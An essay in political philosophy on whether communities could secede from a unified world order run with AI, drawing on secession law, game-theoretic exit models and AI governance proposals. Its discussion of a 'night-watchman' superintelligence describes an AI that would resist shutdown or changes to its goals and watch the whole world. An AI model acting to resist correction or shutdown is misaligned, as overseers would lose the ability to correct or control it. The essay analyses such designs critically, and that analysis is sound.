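If the unified order respects human rights, keeps its agreements and governs everyone fairly, Buchanan's theory gives Aldermoor no right to secede unilaterally, however much its people want to. They might object that living under a power nobody can resist is itself an injustice, which is close to what republicans mean by domination. But if that counted, every unified order would be unjust merely by existing, and every community in it could leave. Buchanan's list does include a more modest ground, the breach of an agreement, which could justify secession if the merger treaty promised the valley its own courts and the order persistently overrode them. Aldermoor's right to secede therefore depends partly on the terms it negotiated at the start.

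Wellman's theory is much more permissive. In a world of eight billion people, Aldermoor's 50,000 make up about six in every million, so losing their taxes would hardly affect the order. The valley could probably run itself with its own AI. It is less certain that the order could still perform its common functions. It could go on running hospitals elsewhere, but if one of its functions is to ensure that nobody anywhere builds a certain weapon, a single uninspected valley might make that impossible. Wellman would then deny Aldermoor the right to secede unless it accepted inspection after leaving.

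For Margalit and Raz, whether a community may secede depends on what kind of group it is. An old valley community with its own dialect, customs and church might qualify, but Alexander's colony of dieters would not.

Being a permanent minority is another possible ground for secession, though philosophers have not yet worked it out in detail. People who lose a democratic vote can usually hope to win a later one, but people who want human judges everywhere may never win in an order where almost everyone prefers AI judges. The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks such lasting alienation deserves an institutional response if the group respects basic justice, but that the response should usually be more self-government inside the state. Self-government would fit Aldermoor fairly well, since most of its people object to the AI judges and not to the order as a whole.

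### Who would judge the order?

Buchanan's theory depends on a finding of injustice, and in a unified order the government accused of the injustice would also run the courts. Margalit and Raz thought an impartial tribunal would be "a far superior solution" to letting groups judge their own case. They settled for the groups' own judgement because no international body could reliably enforce a tribunal's rulings, and they saw no prospect of one that could.

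A unified order would supply the enforcement they lacked. By their reasoning, Aldermoor should then take its case to the tribunal instead of deciding for itself. But the only agency able to enforce the ruling would also be a party to the case, so even a tribunal with the power to enforce its rulings might not be impartial.

Wellman's theory requires fewer findings of fault because it relies on a vote, and anyone can check the count. But someone must still certify that the common functions would survive secession, and an order that wanted to keep the valley would have a strong incentive to find that they wouldn't. Margalit and Raz's condition about motives would be even easier to abuse.

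### Courts in the United States and Canada

Existing courts have ruled on secession, and the judges have usually belonged to the larger side. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the US Supreme Court considered whether Texas could recover federal bonds that its Confederate government had sold during the Civil War. The court could hear the suit only if Texas was a state of the Union, and Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that it had never stopped being one. He wrote that the Union was perpetual and that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states. He did not say how the other states would consent, and no state has sought their consent since.

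As Lincoln's treasury secretary, Chase had raised money for the war against the Confederacy. The Union army had in any case settled the matter four years earlier, so we can learn little from the judgment about what a court can do while a dispute is still open.

In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, and the federal government afterwards asked Canada's Supreme Court whether the province could leave unilaterally. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue its side. In the *Quebec Secession Reference* (1998), the court ruled that neither Canadian nor international law gave Quebec a right to secede unilaterally. But it also ruled that if a clear majority in Quebec voted to secede on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate in good faith. The talks would have to cover borders, the national debt and the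 rights of minorities, including Indigenous peoples.

Both sides claimed victory, which suggests that a court can be fairly independent even when one side appoints its judges. But the judges set no percentage for a clear majority and no deadline, and they did not say what would follow if honest negotiations failed. They left politicians to decide what was clear, and in the *Clarity Act* (2000) the federal parliament gave that decision to its own House of Commons. The state that a province wants to leave therefore now judges whether the province has properly asked to go.

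Alberta, an oil-rich province with a long-standing resentment of the federal government, has come closest to testing these rules. Its premier, Danielle Smith, opposed independence but called a referendum under pressure from separatists in her own party. On 19 October 2026, Albertans chose between remaining in Canada and starting the legal process for a binding referendum on separation (Cournoyer, 2026, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*). With more than 1.5 million votes counted, 76% had chosen to remain and 24% to start the process (ABC News, 2026, *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity*). First Nations communities voted overwhelmingly to remain.

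Smith then promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she is premier (BNN Bloomberg, *‘I will honour this mandate’*, 2026). The separatists have turned to party politics. Jeffrey Rath, one of their leaders, says they will try to "take ownership" of the governing party (Global News, *After decisive defeat, Alberta separatists turn their attention to Smith*, 2026).

If they had won, they would still have needed a binding referendum, a House of Commons finding that its question and majority were clear, successful negotiations, and a constitutional amendment. So the Alberta vote shows that a province can openly debate and vote on leaving, but the duty to negotiate remains untested.

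### Promises in the Soviet Union and Ethiopia

Some constitutions promise a right to secede. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this is a mistake, because minorities could use the threat of leaving as a veto. Buchanan answers that a constitution can make secession difficult without making it impossible, as the US Constitution does with amendments. He adds that wary parties may need the promise before they will join a new union, which would also apply to a merger.

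Article 72 of the Soviet Union's *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977) gave each of the fifteen republics the right to secede freely. It laid down no procedure. In March 1990 Lithuania declared independence anyway, and three weeks later Moscow passed a law explaining how to leave. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law on Secession from the USSR* (1990), a translation in an online archive, sets out these stages:

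1. The republic's legislature calls a referendum, on its own initiative or after a petition by a tenth of the voters. The vote takes place six to nine months later.
2. Two-thirds of all eligible voters must support leaving. Autonomous regions vote separately and may choose to stay in the Union.
3. The Union's Congress of People's Deputies sets a transition of up to five years, during which Soviet law still applies. The two sides must settle borders, military bases, property and debts, and the republic pays to resettle anyone who moves out.
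4. In the final year, a tenth of the voters can force another referendum. If support has fallen below two-thirds of the electorate, the whole process ends.
5. The Congress confirms that it has satisfied everyone's claims, including those of the other republics. Only then is the republic independent.

If the first referendum fails, the republic must wait ten years to hold another. The threshold was also higher than it looks. With 80% turnout, it requires

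0.667 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 83%

of the votes cast. In March 1991 about 78% of Estonian voters chose independence on a turnout of 83%, which came to about 65% of the electorate and would have failed.

The Union itself could not have met this standard. Mikhail Gorbachev held a referendum on preserving it that same month. *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991), a report by the CSCE, a US government commission, describes the vote as an attempt to undercut the independence movements. Six republics refused to take part. According to figures in the Presidential Library's *All-Union referendum on ‘Preservation of renovated Union’*, 113.5 million of the 185.6 million registered voters, or 61%, voted in favour.

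No republic completed the legal procedure. The Baltic states rejected it, saying they had never lawfully joined the Union. Moscow cut off Lithuania's oil in 1990, and Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius in January 1991. Armenia scheduled a referendum to fit the law's timetable and voted overwhelmingly to leave in September 1991. By then a failed coup in Moscow had broken the central government's power, and the Soviet leadership had recognised the Baltic states. The Union dissolved that December, soon after Armenia's five-year transition would have begun.

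Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an unconditional right to self-determination, including secession. In 1993 Buchanan had advised the transitional government to attach procedural requirements to any right to secede, and Article 39 includes several. Two-thirds of the group's legislative council must approve, the federal government must organise a referendum within three years, and a majority must vote to leave. The federal government then hands over its powers, and the two sides divide their assets as the law prescribes. The text requires only a simple majority in the referendum, and the three years are a deadline for the government, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two supermajorities and a waiting period.

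Ethiopia's procedure for secession is far easier on paper than the Soviet one, but nobody has carried it through. Eritrea left after voting for independence in 1993, before the constitution existed. Disputes about the right to secede go to the House of the Federation, a chamber of representatives from the country's nations and peoples, rather than to an independent court.

The constitution sets a similar deadline for groups that want their own state within Ethiopia. The Sidama people's council asked for one in July 2018, which gave the authorities a year to hold a referendum. They missed the deadline, dozens of people died in the unrest that followed, and the referendum took place four months late. About 98% voted in favour and the Sidama got their state, but the constitution had provided no remedy for the delay.

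### Liechtenstein and the European Union

Liechtenstein has had the most permissive clause since 2003. Under Article 4 of its constitution, a majority of the voting citizens in any of its eleven communes can begin the process of leaving. A law or a treaty then sets the terms, and if there is a treaty, the commune votes again after negotiations. The smallest commune, Planken, has about 500 people, so the clause would satisfy almost any choice theorist. But the country as a whole still has to pass the law or agree to the treaty, and the article has no provision for a refusal. No commune has tried to leave.

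Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union covers states leaving a union, so it is closer to withdrawal from a merger than to Aldermoor's secession. A member decides to leave under its own constitution and notifies the others. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of the remaining governments must approve the terms they negotiate. If they reach no agreement within two years, the member leaves anyway, unless it and all the other governments agree to more time.

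The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, by 51.9% to 48.1%, and gave notice in March 2017. In December 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the country could cancel its notice without anyone's permission. The EU's Council and Commission had argued against this. The UK parliament then rejected the withdrawal agreement three times, and the two sides extended the deadline three times. The country left on 31 January 2020 with an agreement that covered its debts to the EU budget, the rights of citizens living abroad, and the Irish border.

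Brexit also raised the problem of minorities inside the departing territory. In Scotland, 62% of voters had chosen to remain in the EU. The Scottish government wanted another independence referendum, but in 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not call one without London's consent. The UK had left the EU after a simple majority vote, but it did not have to let Scotland leave the UK in the same way.

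### What made a right usable?

| | Who judged disputes | Deadline | Dividing assets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet law, 1990 | The Union's own legislature | Five years at most, but exit needed final approval | A list of questions to settle | No republic left by this route |
| Ethiopia, Article 39 | A chamber of the federal parliament | Three years to hold the referendum | Left to legislation | Unused |
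| Liechtenstein, Article 4 | Not specified | None | Left to a law or treaty | Unused |
| United States, *Texas v. White* | Federal judges, after the war | None | None | No state has obtained consent |
| Canada, *Quebec Reference* | Federal judges, then the House of Commons | None | Left to negotiation | Duty to negotiate untested |
| EU, Article 50 | The EU's court | Two years, then automatic exit | Left to negotiation | The UK left in 2020 |

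Article 50's deadline probably mattered most, because a member that hasn't reached an agreement by then leaves anyway. Under the Soviet law, a republic that couldn't reach a settlement or win final approval stayed in the Union, so Moscow gained from delay. Article 50's deadline guaranteed that Britain could leave, but it also weakened Britain's bargaining position, since leaving without terms would have hurt Britain more than the EU.

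Advance rules for dividing assets would probably matter more for Aldermoor than they did for Britain. Article 50 contains none, and Britain and the EU still agreed on the money, but Britain kept its own land, army and currency throughout and had relatively little to divide. Aldermoor would have to settle who owned the dam, the data centre and the AI running on it. Without a rule, the order could keep all three until it got the terms it wanted.

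Montenegro is a second success and a closer parallel to secession. Its union with Serbia, formed in 2003, let either republic hold a vote on leaving after three years. The EU brokered the rules, which required 55% support, and a Slovak diplomat chaired the referendum commission. In May 2006, 55.5% voted to leave, and Serbia recognised the new state within weeks. The narrow result was much harder to dispute because the EU, which both sides wanted to please, had set the threshold in advance.

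Outside recognition also helped the Baltic states, which left without an agreed procedure. Many Western governments had never accepted the annexation of 1940, and they quickly restored relations after the coup failed. The Confederacy sought recognition from Britain and France but never got it. The Canadian court expected foreign governments to consider whether each side had negotiated in good faith, which gives both sides a reason to do so even though no judge can make them.

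These features may not fully explain why the departures were peaceful. The EU and Serbia were unwilling to fight to keep a departing member, whereas Lincoln was willing, and so was Moscow for a time. States may also agree to independent judges and binding deadlines mainly when they wouldn't use force anyway. A unified order could copy Article 50's deadline and appoint the best judges available, but it would have no equivalent of the EU's role in Montenegro unless some power outside the order still existed.

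## What limits would a unified order have to put on leaving?

Even a generous unified order would need stricter limits on leaving than the EU's Article 50, which lets any member leave two years after giving notice. Its founders may have merged so that nobody could defect later, and an easy exit would bring back the rivalry they were trying to end. A community that left might also build an AI or a pathogen that endangered everyone else. These risks call for different limits, because a founder that breaks a promise to stay can compensate the others, but no payment would make it safe for a community to breed a pandemic virus.

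### Threats to leave

The best-known case against a right to secede is Sunstein's *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991). Sunstein argued that members who could leave at any time would threaten to do so in ordinary disputes, so a quarrel about the budget might become one about the country's survival. Each side would bargain strategically instead of looking for a compromise, and ethnic and factional conflict would get worse. He preferred to protect minorities through federalism, checks and balances, entrenched civil rights and courts.

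Suppose two AI developers merge their systems. Together they produce 100 a year and share it equally, while each would have 30 alone. Then one of them finds a way to make 60 alone. If it is free to withdraw, it can demand 60 of the 100, and its partner will agree because 40 is still better than 30. If the first developer could make more than 70 alone, no division would keep them both in. At 75, for instance, it would stay only for 75 or more, leaving its partner with at most 25, which is less than the 30 the partner could have alone.

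Before they merge, neither knows whose outside option will rise. Say that each has a 25% chance of seeing its own rise to 60, and that half the time nothing changes. With a right to withdraw, each can expect

0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 50.

Without the right, each gets 50 every time. The average is the same, so a developer that dislikes risk would rather give up the right.

The case for giving it up is stronger if the developers can affect their own outside options. Suppose either can secretly spend 8 on a separate AI, which raises its outside option to 60 if the other does nothing. If both do it, their efforts cancel out and each is back at 30. One developer's yearly income is then:

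| | Partner doesn't prepare to leave | Partner prepares to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares to leave | 60 − 8 = 52 | 50 − 8 = 42 |
| Doesn't prepare | 50 | 40 |

Each partner does better by preparing, whatever the other does, so both prepare and each ends up with 42 instead of 50. They could avoid this by giving up both withdrawal and the separate systems that would make it possible. The United States and China do much the same in AI 2027, when a single successor AI takes over both sides' machines.

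A ban on withdrawal may keep the two developers together when they would do better apart. If one developer's outside option rises to 80 and the other's is 30, they would have 110 separately but only 100 together, so the ban would lose them 10. They could instead agree in advance that a developer may leave if it compensates the other. With a payment of 25, each would end up with 55. But somebody would have to work out what the departing developer's outside option was worth, and that developer would have an incentive to understate it.

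### Protection for the weaker party

A party that gives up the right to withdraw also gives up its protection against its partners. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) use this point to reply to Sunstein in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*. They argue that some unions will never form without a right to leave, because the weaker party would refuse to join.

Their model can be illustrated with two states that produce 30 each alone and 100 together. Every year one of them controls the federal government and proposes how to divide the 100. The other can accept the proposal or refuse to cooperate. If it refuses, each state gets only the 30 it produces alone, minus 10 for the disruption. The state in control therefore offers 20 and keeps 80.

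If the states control the government equally often, each averages 50 and both are glad to join. But if one of them is in control nine years out of ten, the weaker state can expect only

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26,

which is less than the 30 it has alone. It will refuse to join, even though union could make both states richer. The dominant state may promise a fairer share, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once its partner was inside.

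Now suppose that the weaker state can secede at a one-off cost of 2, and that both states value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In the years when the dominant state is in control, it has to offer about 24.8 to keep its partner from leaving. The weaker state then expects

0.9 × 24.8 + 0.1 × 80 ≈ 30.3,

so it joins. Nobody ever secedes, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the clause had no effect.

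The right to secede is less useful to a party with almost no influence. With these numbers, a state would still refuse to join if its partner were in control more than about 96% of the time. Aldermoor, which has six of every million people in the world, would be well past that point. But the right would still matter a great deal to a community already inside. A state that never controlled the government would get 29.8 a year if it could secede and 20 if it couldn't.

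The weaker state gets the extra money by threatening to leave, but this doesn't seem to be blackmail, as Sunstein might call it, because the state is only trying not to end up poorer than it was before it joined. The developer whose outside option rose to 60, however, was already getting 50, well above the 30 it had at the start, and used its good luck to take more. An exit clause could treat the two cases differently by letting a member leave with the value it brought in while making it hand over anything above that. The weaker state could still fall back on its 30, and the developer would gain nothing by threatening to leave.

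Leventoglu and colleagues also compare secession with the protections Sunstein prefers. A community that can leave doesn't need a court to change the majority's policy, and it doesn't have to list in advance every interest it might want to protect. It also doesn't impose its wishes on the majority, as it would with a veto. But leaving is burdensome, so the threat deters only serious abuses. And because a community has to decide to secede collectively, the right doesn't help a dissident whose neighbours want to stay.

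In Burma, the Burman majority made up about two-thirds of the population, and leaders of the smaller hill peoples agreed to join an independent Burma only if they could leave it again. The 1947 constitution gave some of the new states that right, starting ten years after independence. In 1962 the army seized power, citing the danger that the country would break up, and the right to leave ended along with the constitution. The promise helped to form the union, as the model predicts, but it did not protect the people who had relied on it.

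Few federations promise their members a right to leave. Leventoglu and colleagues count only four current constitutions with an explicit right to secede, those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. By contrast, 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause. They suggest that sovereign states can trust a treaty's exit clause because forcing a state to stay would be hard. In a federation, the other members may block a departure, or ties may grow so close that leaving would do any member too much harm. Weak parties foresee this and don't join, so the federations that do form are mostly ones whose members never needed an exit clause. Conquest also produced many federations, and a conqueror has little reason to let members leave.

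A merger of AI systems would begin like a treaty, among parties that can still refuse, and then bind them more tightly than any federation. The founders would therefore have good reason to ask for an exit clause, but it might be worthless within a few years.

Even a secession clause that no court can enforce may have some effect. In *Constitutional secession clauses*, Chen and Ordeshook (1994) modeled a federation as a game among three members and found two possible stable patterns. In one, a disadvantaged member secedes and the others let it go. In the other, it stays because they would punish it for leaving. Members can learn from the constitution which pattern to expect. But this works only if several members have to coordinate their response, whereas a single enforcer could decide alone whether to punish a community that left.

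A vague rule on secession seems to be worse than either a clear right or a clear ban. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2019) found that when a constitution is ambiguous about secession, separatist movements gain support and violence increases, but the movements are no more likely to succeed. Catalonia and Iraqi Kurdistan fit this pattern. Founders who want to forbid withdrawal should therefore probably say so plainly, even if that makes it harder to win support for the merger.

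### When one community can endanger all the others

The security argument applies even to a community that made no promise to stay. Suppose there are 1,000 independent communities able to make a pandemic virus, each careful enough to have only a 0.1% chance of releasing one in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With ten such communities, it would be about 1%. Every community that leaves and acquires the ability therefore adds to the danger, however well it governs itself. Most of the people in danger had no vote on whether it could leave.

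This justifies limiting what communities may do after they leave, a weaker restriction than a ban on leaving. If inspection could reduce each community's yearly risk to one in a million, the total yearly risk from all 1,000 would be about 0.1%. Aldermoor could then have its own courts, taxes and flag, as long as it let inspectors into its laboratories and data centre. People who wanted independence in order to be left alone might find this offer unappealing.

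How much a unified order must limit leaving also depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. If vaccines took a day to make and every building filtered its air, an enclave that was careless with pathogens would mostly endanger its own residents.

### A night watchman for the world

One proposal tries to keep common rules to a minimum. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), named after Nozick's minimal state, that would do little except keep the peace. Neyman, who works on AI alignment, imagines a world where the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and war is a real possibility, but researchers have largely learned how to make an AI pursue the goals they intend. The major powers would jointly write down the night watchman's duties and monitor its training closely enough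 to be confident that nobody had hidden a back door in it.

The night watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime, including single murders, to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack was bound to fail. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The ASI would have to watch the whole world to do this, though Neyman wants it to be as unobtrusive as possible.

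Other superintelligences are the main threat to such a system. The night watchman would prevent people from training them or audit them to make sure they wouldn't interfere with its duties. It would keep improving itself so that other people's AIs could become more capable without overtaking it. It would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its goals except by a procedure agreed beforehand. Neyman also wants it to block extortion in negotiations, early claims to space, and other forms of lock-in such as dictatorships enforced by AI.

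Changing the night watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers. The rule would not name the United States or China, because they may no longer be important in a hundred years. Aldermoor would have no vote, and any one major power could keep the night watchman in place against everyone else's wishes.

These duties don't forbid secession. But if Aldermoor declared independence and its old government sent in troops, the night watchman would have to determine whether the secession was valid, and so whether the troops were invading a sovereign state or policing their own territory. Neyman suggests several ways to settle unclear cases. A panel of people or AIs might decide, or the ASI might work out what a panel would have agreed to. The ASI might also work out a fair bargain among the world's powers, weighted by their power, but that would give the valley's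 wishes almost no weight.

One reader discussing the proposal pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If an ASI makes war impossible, somebody has to decide what happens when talks fail. Keeping existing borders and property would be an obvious choice on Earth, but it would favour states over communities that want to leave them, because a government that keeps Aldermoor whenever talks fail has no need to offer it anything.

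A more basic objection is that a worldwide monopoly of force is dangerous in itself. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred even a world of rival states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. An order run by AI might not collapse. Neyman replies that the night watchman's role is too limited to decide much about the future, though he concedes that some versions of its duties could cause lock-in. He also considers splitting the job among several systems. An American and a Chinese system might oversee each other, or one system might choose an action, another check that it was permitted, and a third carry it out.

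The night watchman's duties are narrow, but an AI able to disarm Russia could do far more than those duties require. On the republican view, such an AI would dominate people even if it never overstepped. Whether anyone could safely trust such an agency is a separate problem, and much of the disagreement about it comes from different fears. As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes, people most worried about catastrophic misuse of AI tend to accept some concentration of power. Those most worried about lock-in would rather spread power out and tolerate some disorder. Both groups are trying to avoid an irreversible mistake, and nobody has good estimates of how likely either mistake is.

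### A treaty that binds the countries that leave it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would enforce one common rule without building a superintelligence to do it. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that superintelligence built with current methods could well cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt its development until it was safe, possibly for decades. Members would keep their own governments and armies, so the treaty would not create a unified order. But a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban everywhere, including in countries that never joined.

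The treaty forbids anyone to train an AI using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for training runs above 10²². To enforce these limits, members would have to put every "covered chip cluster" in a monitored facility. A cluster is covered if its linked AI chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. At realistic efficiency they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

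Article XV deals with withdrawal, in four paragraphs.

The first makes the treaty unlimited in duration, so a country can't just wait for it to expire.

The second lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording that comes from older arms-control treaties. No court or council has to agree with the country's decision. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

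The third requires the country, during those 12 months, to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must transfer all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place approved by the treaty's Executive Council, or permanently disable them. The council initially consists of the United States and China. The article contains no promise of compensation.

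The fourth leaves the country exposed to what the treaty calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, members may respond with cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. Members may not use them to annex territory or change a government, and must stop once the threat is over.

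Leaving would change a country's position roughly as follows:

| | As a member | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Keeps them, under monitoring | Gives them up or disables them |
| Smaller, unconnected sets of chips | Keeps them | Apparently keeps them |
| New AI chips | May buy them, with tracking | Members refuse to supply them |
| Large AI models that already exist | May run them on monitored chips | Must be unable to run them |
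| If another country suspects cheating | Can use the treaty's dispute procedure | Has no guaranteed hearing |
| Strikes on a forbidden AI project | Possible | Possible |

A country that leaves keeps its territory, its army and its ordinary computers, and no longer has to allow routine inspections. But it ends up with less AI than if it had stayed. If the valley of Aldermoor were a member and its hospital used a cluster of 40 H100s to read scans, Aldermoor would have to give up all 40 to leave. In Hohfeld's terms, the country has a power to end its membership but gains no immunity from the treaty's main prohibition.

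It is less clear what happens if the inspectors are not satisfied after 12 months. Under the Soviet law of 1990, a republic could not leave until the Union confirmed that every claim was settled. Article XV contains no such condition, so the country's withdrawal would apparently still take effect. But the text adds that cooperation helps everyone avoid protective actions, which is a fairly plain warning that a country might face them if it didn't cooperate.

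Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for making withdrawal this hard. One country's superintelligence could kill people everywhere, and if one country left to race to build it, others might follow. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though it was no longer a party, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for the fourth paragraph. The sanctions did not make North Korea stop, which helps explain the third paragraph. They say they found no real precedent for requiring a country to give up so much when it leaves.

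They also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could move their most important AI hardware to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Under any of these measures, a country might lose the use of its chips on the day it gave notice.

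If the danger is as great as the authors believe, something like the third and fourth paragraphs seems hard to avoid. A ban that a country can escape by giving a year's notice doesn't protect anyone from extinction. But the treaty also gives most members very little voice. The Executive Council can amend it without asking the other countries, which can only make recommendations. A country that joined when the limit was 16 chips could later see it cut to 8, with no remedy except to leave and lose the rest.

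The limits might well have to tighten. The amount of computation needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a cluster as dangerous as 16 chips are today would need only

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

of a chip. For this reason the treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Protective actions can be aimed at such research even in countries that have left, so independence would not restore full freedom to do science. The draft mainly controls the training of new models. Its authors warn that if existing models became dangerous merely to run, the controls would have to be more invasive still.

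### Does cruelty justify intervention?

An enclave that poses no danger to its neighbours can still treat its own members terribly. Neyman's night watchman would stop a genocide there but would leave a few murders to the local government, so nobody would stop them if that government was doing the killing. A unified order therefore has to decide whether its common rules protect people inside an enclave or only those outside.

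The case for protecting people inside an enclave is intuitive. A prisoner being tortured can't use a right to leave, and suffers just as much if the torture is a local custom. In a world of many states, people often tolerate foreign cruelty because stopping it would take a war that might kill more people than it saved. That reason is much weaker for an enforcer that can disable weapons without hurting anyone.

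If digital minds can suffer, the stakes could be very large. Suppose Aldermoor's data centre ran 1,000 of them at 100 times human speed. Together they would have 100,000 years of experience each calendar year, twice as much as the valley's 50,000 human residents. An order that protected only the humans would leave most of the experience in the valley unprotected.

However, an enforcer with the authority to stop cruelty also has the authority to define it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that people already disagree about whether outsiders who intervene over religious schooling, family practices or the shunning of former members are preventing domination or imposing their own values. This could be harder to judge if the enforcer is far more capable than the community, because the community may be unable to contest the enforcer's claims about it.

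Mistakes would also be common if serious cruelty were rare. Suppose 10 enclaves out of 1,000 are seriously cruel, and inspectors correctly identify 95% of both the cruel ones and the decent ones. They will catch 9 or 10 of the cruel enclaves and wrongly accuse about

990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

of the others. If an accusation led straight to a raid, more than four raids in five would hit a decent community. With digital minds the inspectors would do worse, since nobody knows how to tell whether a program is suffering. An enforcer that acted on weak evidence might shut down a harmless archive, or "rescue" minds that were content.

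John Stuart Mill suggested a compromise in *On Liberty* (1859), when many Americans wanted to suppress polygamy among the Mormons in Utah. He disliked polygamy intensely but denied that any community had a right to force another to be civilised. He thought people who objected could send missionaries but should not use force, as long as the Mormons left other nations alone and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone who was dissatisfied, and the victims had not asked outsiders for help.

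Mill's conditions are a reasonable starting point for adults who know they can leave. They would let the order rescue a person who asks for help without reforming the community she came from. But they don't work for young children, or for anyone who has no way to send a message. A digital mind may have no contact with the outside except what its owner provides, so outsiders can't infer anything from its silence.

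For such cases the order could forbid a short list of acts, such as torture, starvation and killing, and let outsiders check on those who can't speak for themselves. A credible report might lead first to a visit and a private conversation, and the order would use force only if the evidence held up. This would miss some subtle cruelty and still intrude on innocent communities, but the alternative is to abandon the people least able to escape.

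Inspection for dangerous AI would make some of this easier, since inspectors would already be visiting every large data centre. Under the draft treaty, however, inspectors on short-notice visits could pass on only information relevant to the treaty, so that members needn't fear spying. An inspector who found thousands of suffering minds would apparently have to keep quiet about them. If the treaty allowed her to report them, communities would have more reason to worry about what else she might report.

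*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a ban on building digital minds that never want to leave would expand the enforcer's power even further, because the enforcer would need authority over which minds people may create.

### The part that nobody can leave

Someone has to enforce all these limits and the right to leave, but the enforcer's rules needn't last forever. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* distinguishes an entrenched framework, which people can change if enough of them agree, from one that is locked in. Most constitutions are entrenched, and so is Neyman's night watchman, which the major powers could retire together. But if changing a framework takes broad enough agreement, the difference may hardly matter in practice. The paper would accept that risk, on the grounds that if something has to be locked in, it should be the framework that leaves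 the most choices open within it.

Changing the framework collectively is still different from leaving it unilaterally. A community that could exempt itself from the enforcer could also stop its own people from leaving, so an order that guarantees everyone's right to leave their community cannot let anyone leave the enforcer's jurisdiction.

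## Can a right to leave be real when one agency holds decisive power?

An enforcer that nobody can leave may still promise everyone the right to leave their own community. The value of that promise depends on where people could go and how hard it would be to move. The heaviest burden x that a ruler can impose on a resident without losing her is u − o + c, where u is the value of her life at home, o is the value of her outside option, and c is the cost of moving. When many states share the world, each ruler has little control over o, because others govern the places she might go. In a unified order, one agency can set x, o and c.

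Suppose life in Aldermoor is worth 100 to the nurse. The agency gives newcomers the worst housing everywhere and bars them from good jobs, which holds o at 20. It also charges so much for exit permits that moving costs her 60. The limit is then

100 − 20 + 60 = 140.

Suppose a resident of the valley would lose more by leaving than her life there is worth to her. The agency could then take everything she values about that life, and she would still be worse off if she left. She keeps her legal right to leave, but it does not restrain the agency.

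A kinder agency might offer her a good flat on the coast and a free train, so that o = 95 and c = 0, and the limit would fall to 5. But the agency could raise it back to 140 the next month, so the terms on a given day matter less than whether anything prevents the agency from changing them.

### Burdens that follow people everywhere

Even if the terms never changed, moving between communities would restrain only the communities. Suppose the order imposes a burden t on everyone, wherever they live. It could be a tax or constant surveillance. The nurse stays in Aldermoor as long as

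u − x − t ≥ o − t − c.

The order takes t from both places, so t cancels out of the comparison. Free movement may keep Aldermoor's council and the coastal city's mayor in check, but it doesn't limit how much the order takes. Alexander's islanders can leave one another's governments by moving, but they still have to pay UniGov's taxes.

A single exempt place would change that. If an enclave free of t would take the nurse in, life there is worth 60 to her and the move costs 5, then the order can impose at most

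100 − 60 + 5 = 45

before she goes, even if Aldermoor's council takes nothing. The enclave would protect people who never set foot in it, as long as it had room for them and the order minded losing them. An order that relied on machines for its work might not mind.

### No refuge and no comparison

Kant, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), expected a universal monarchy to fail because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He contrasted the peace of despotism, which he called the "burial ground of freedom", with a peace that rival states maintain through the balance between them. AI removes much of his reason for expecting a collapse. A human emperor depends on distant governors who may ignore him, but copies of one AI could apply the same law everywhere, so the despotism might last.

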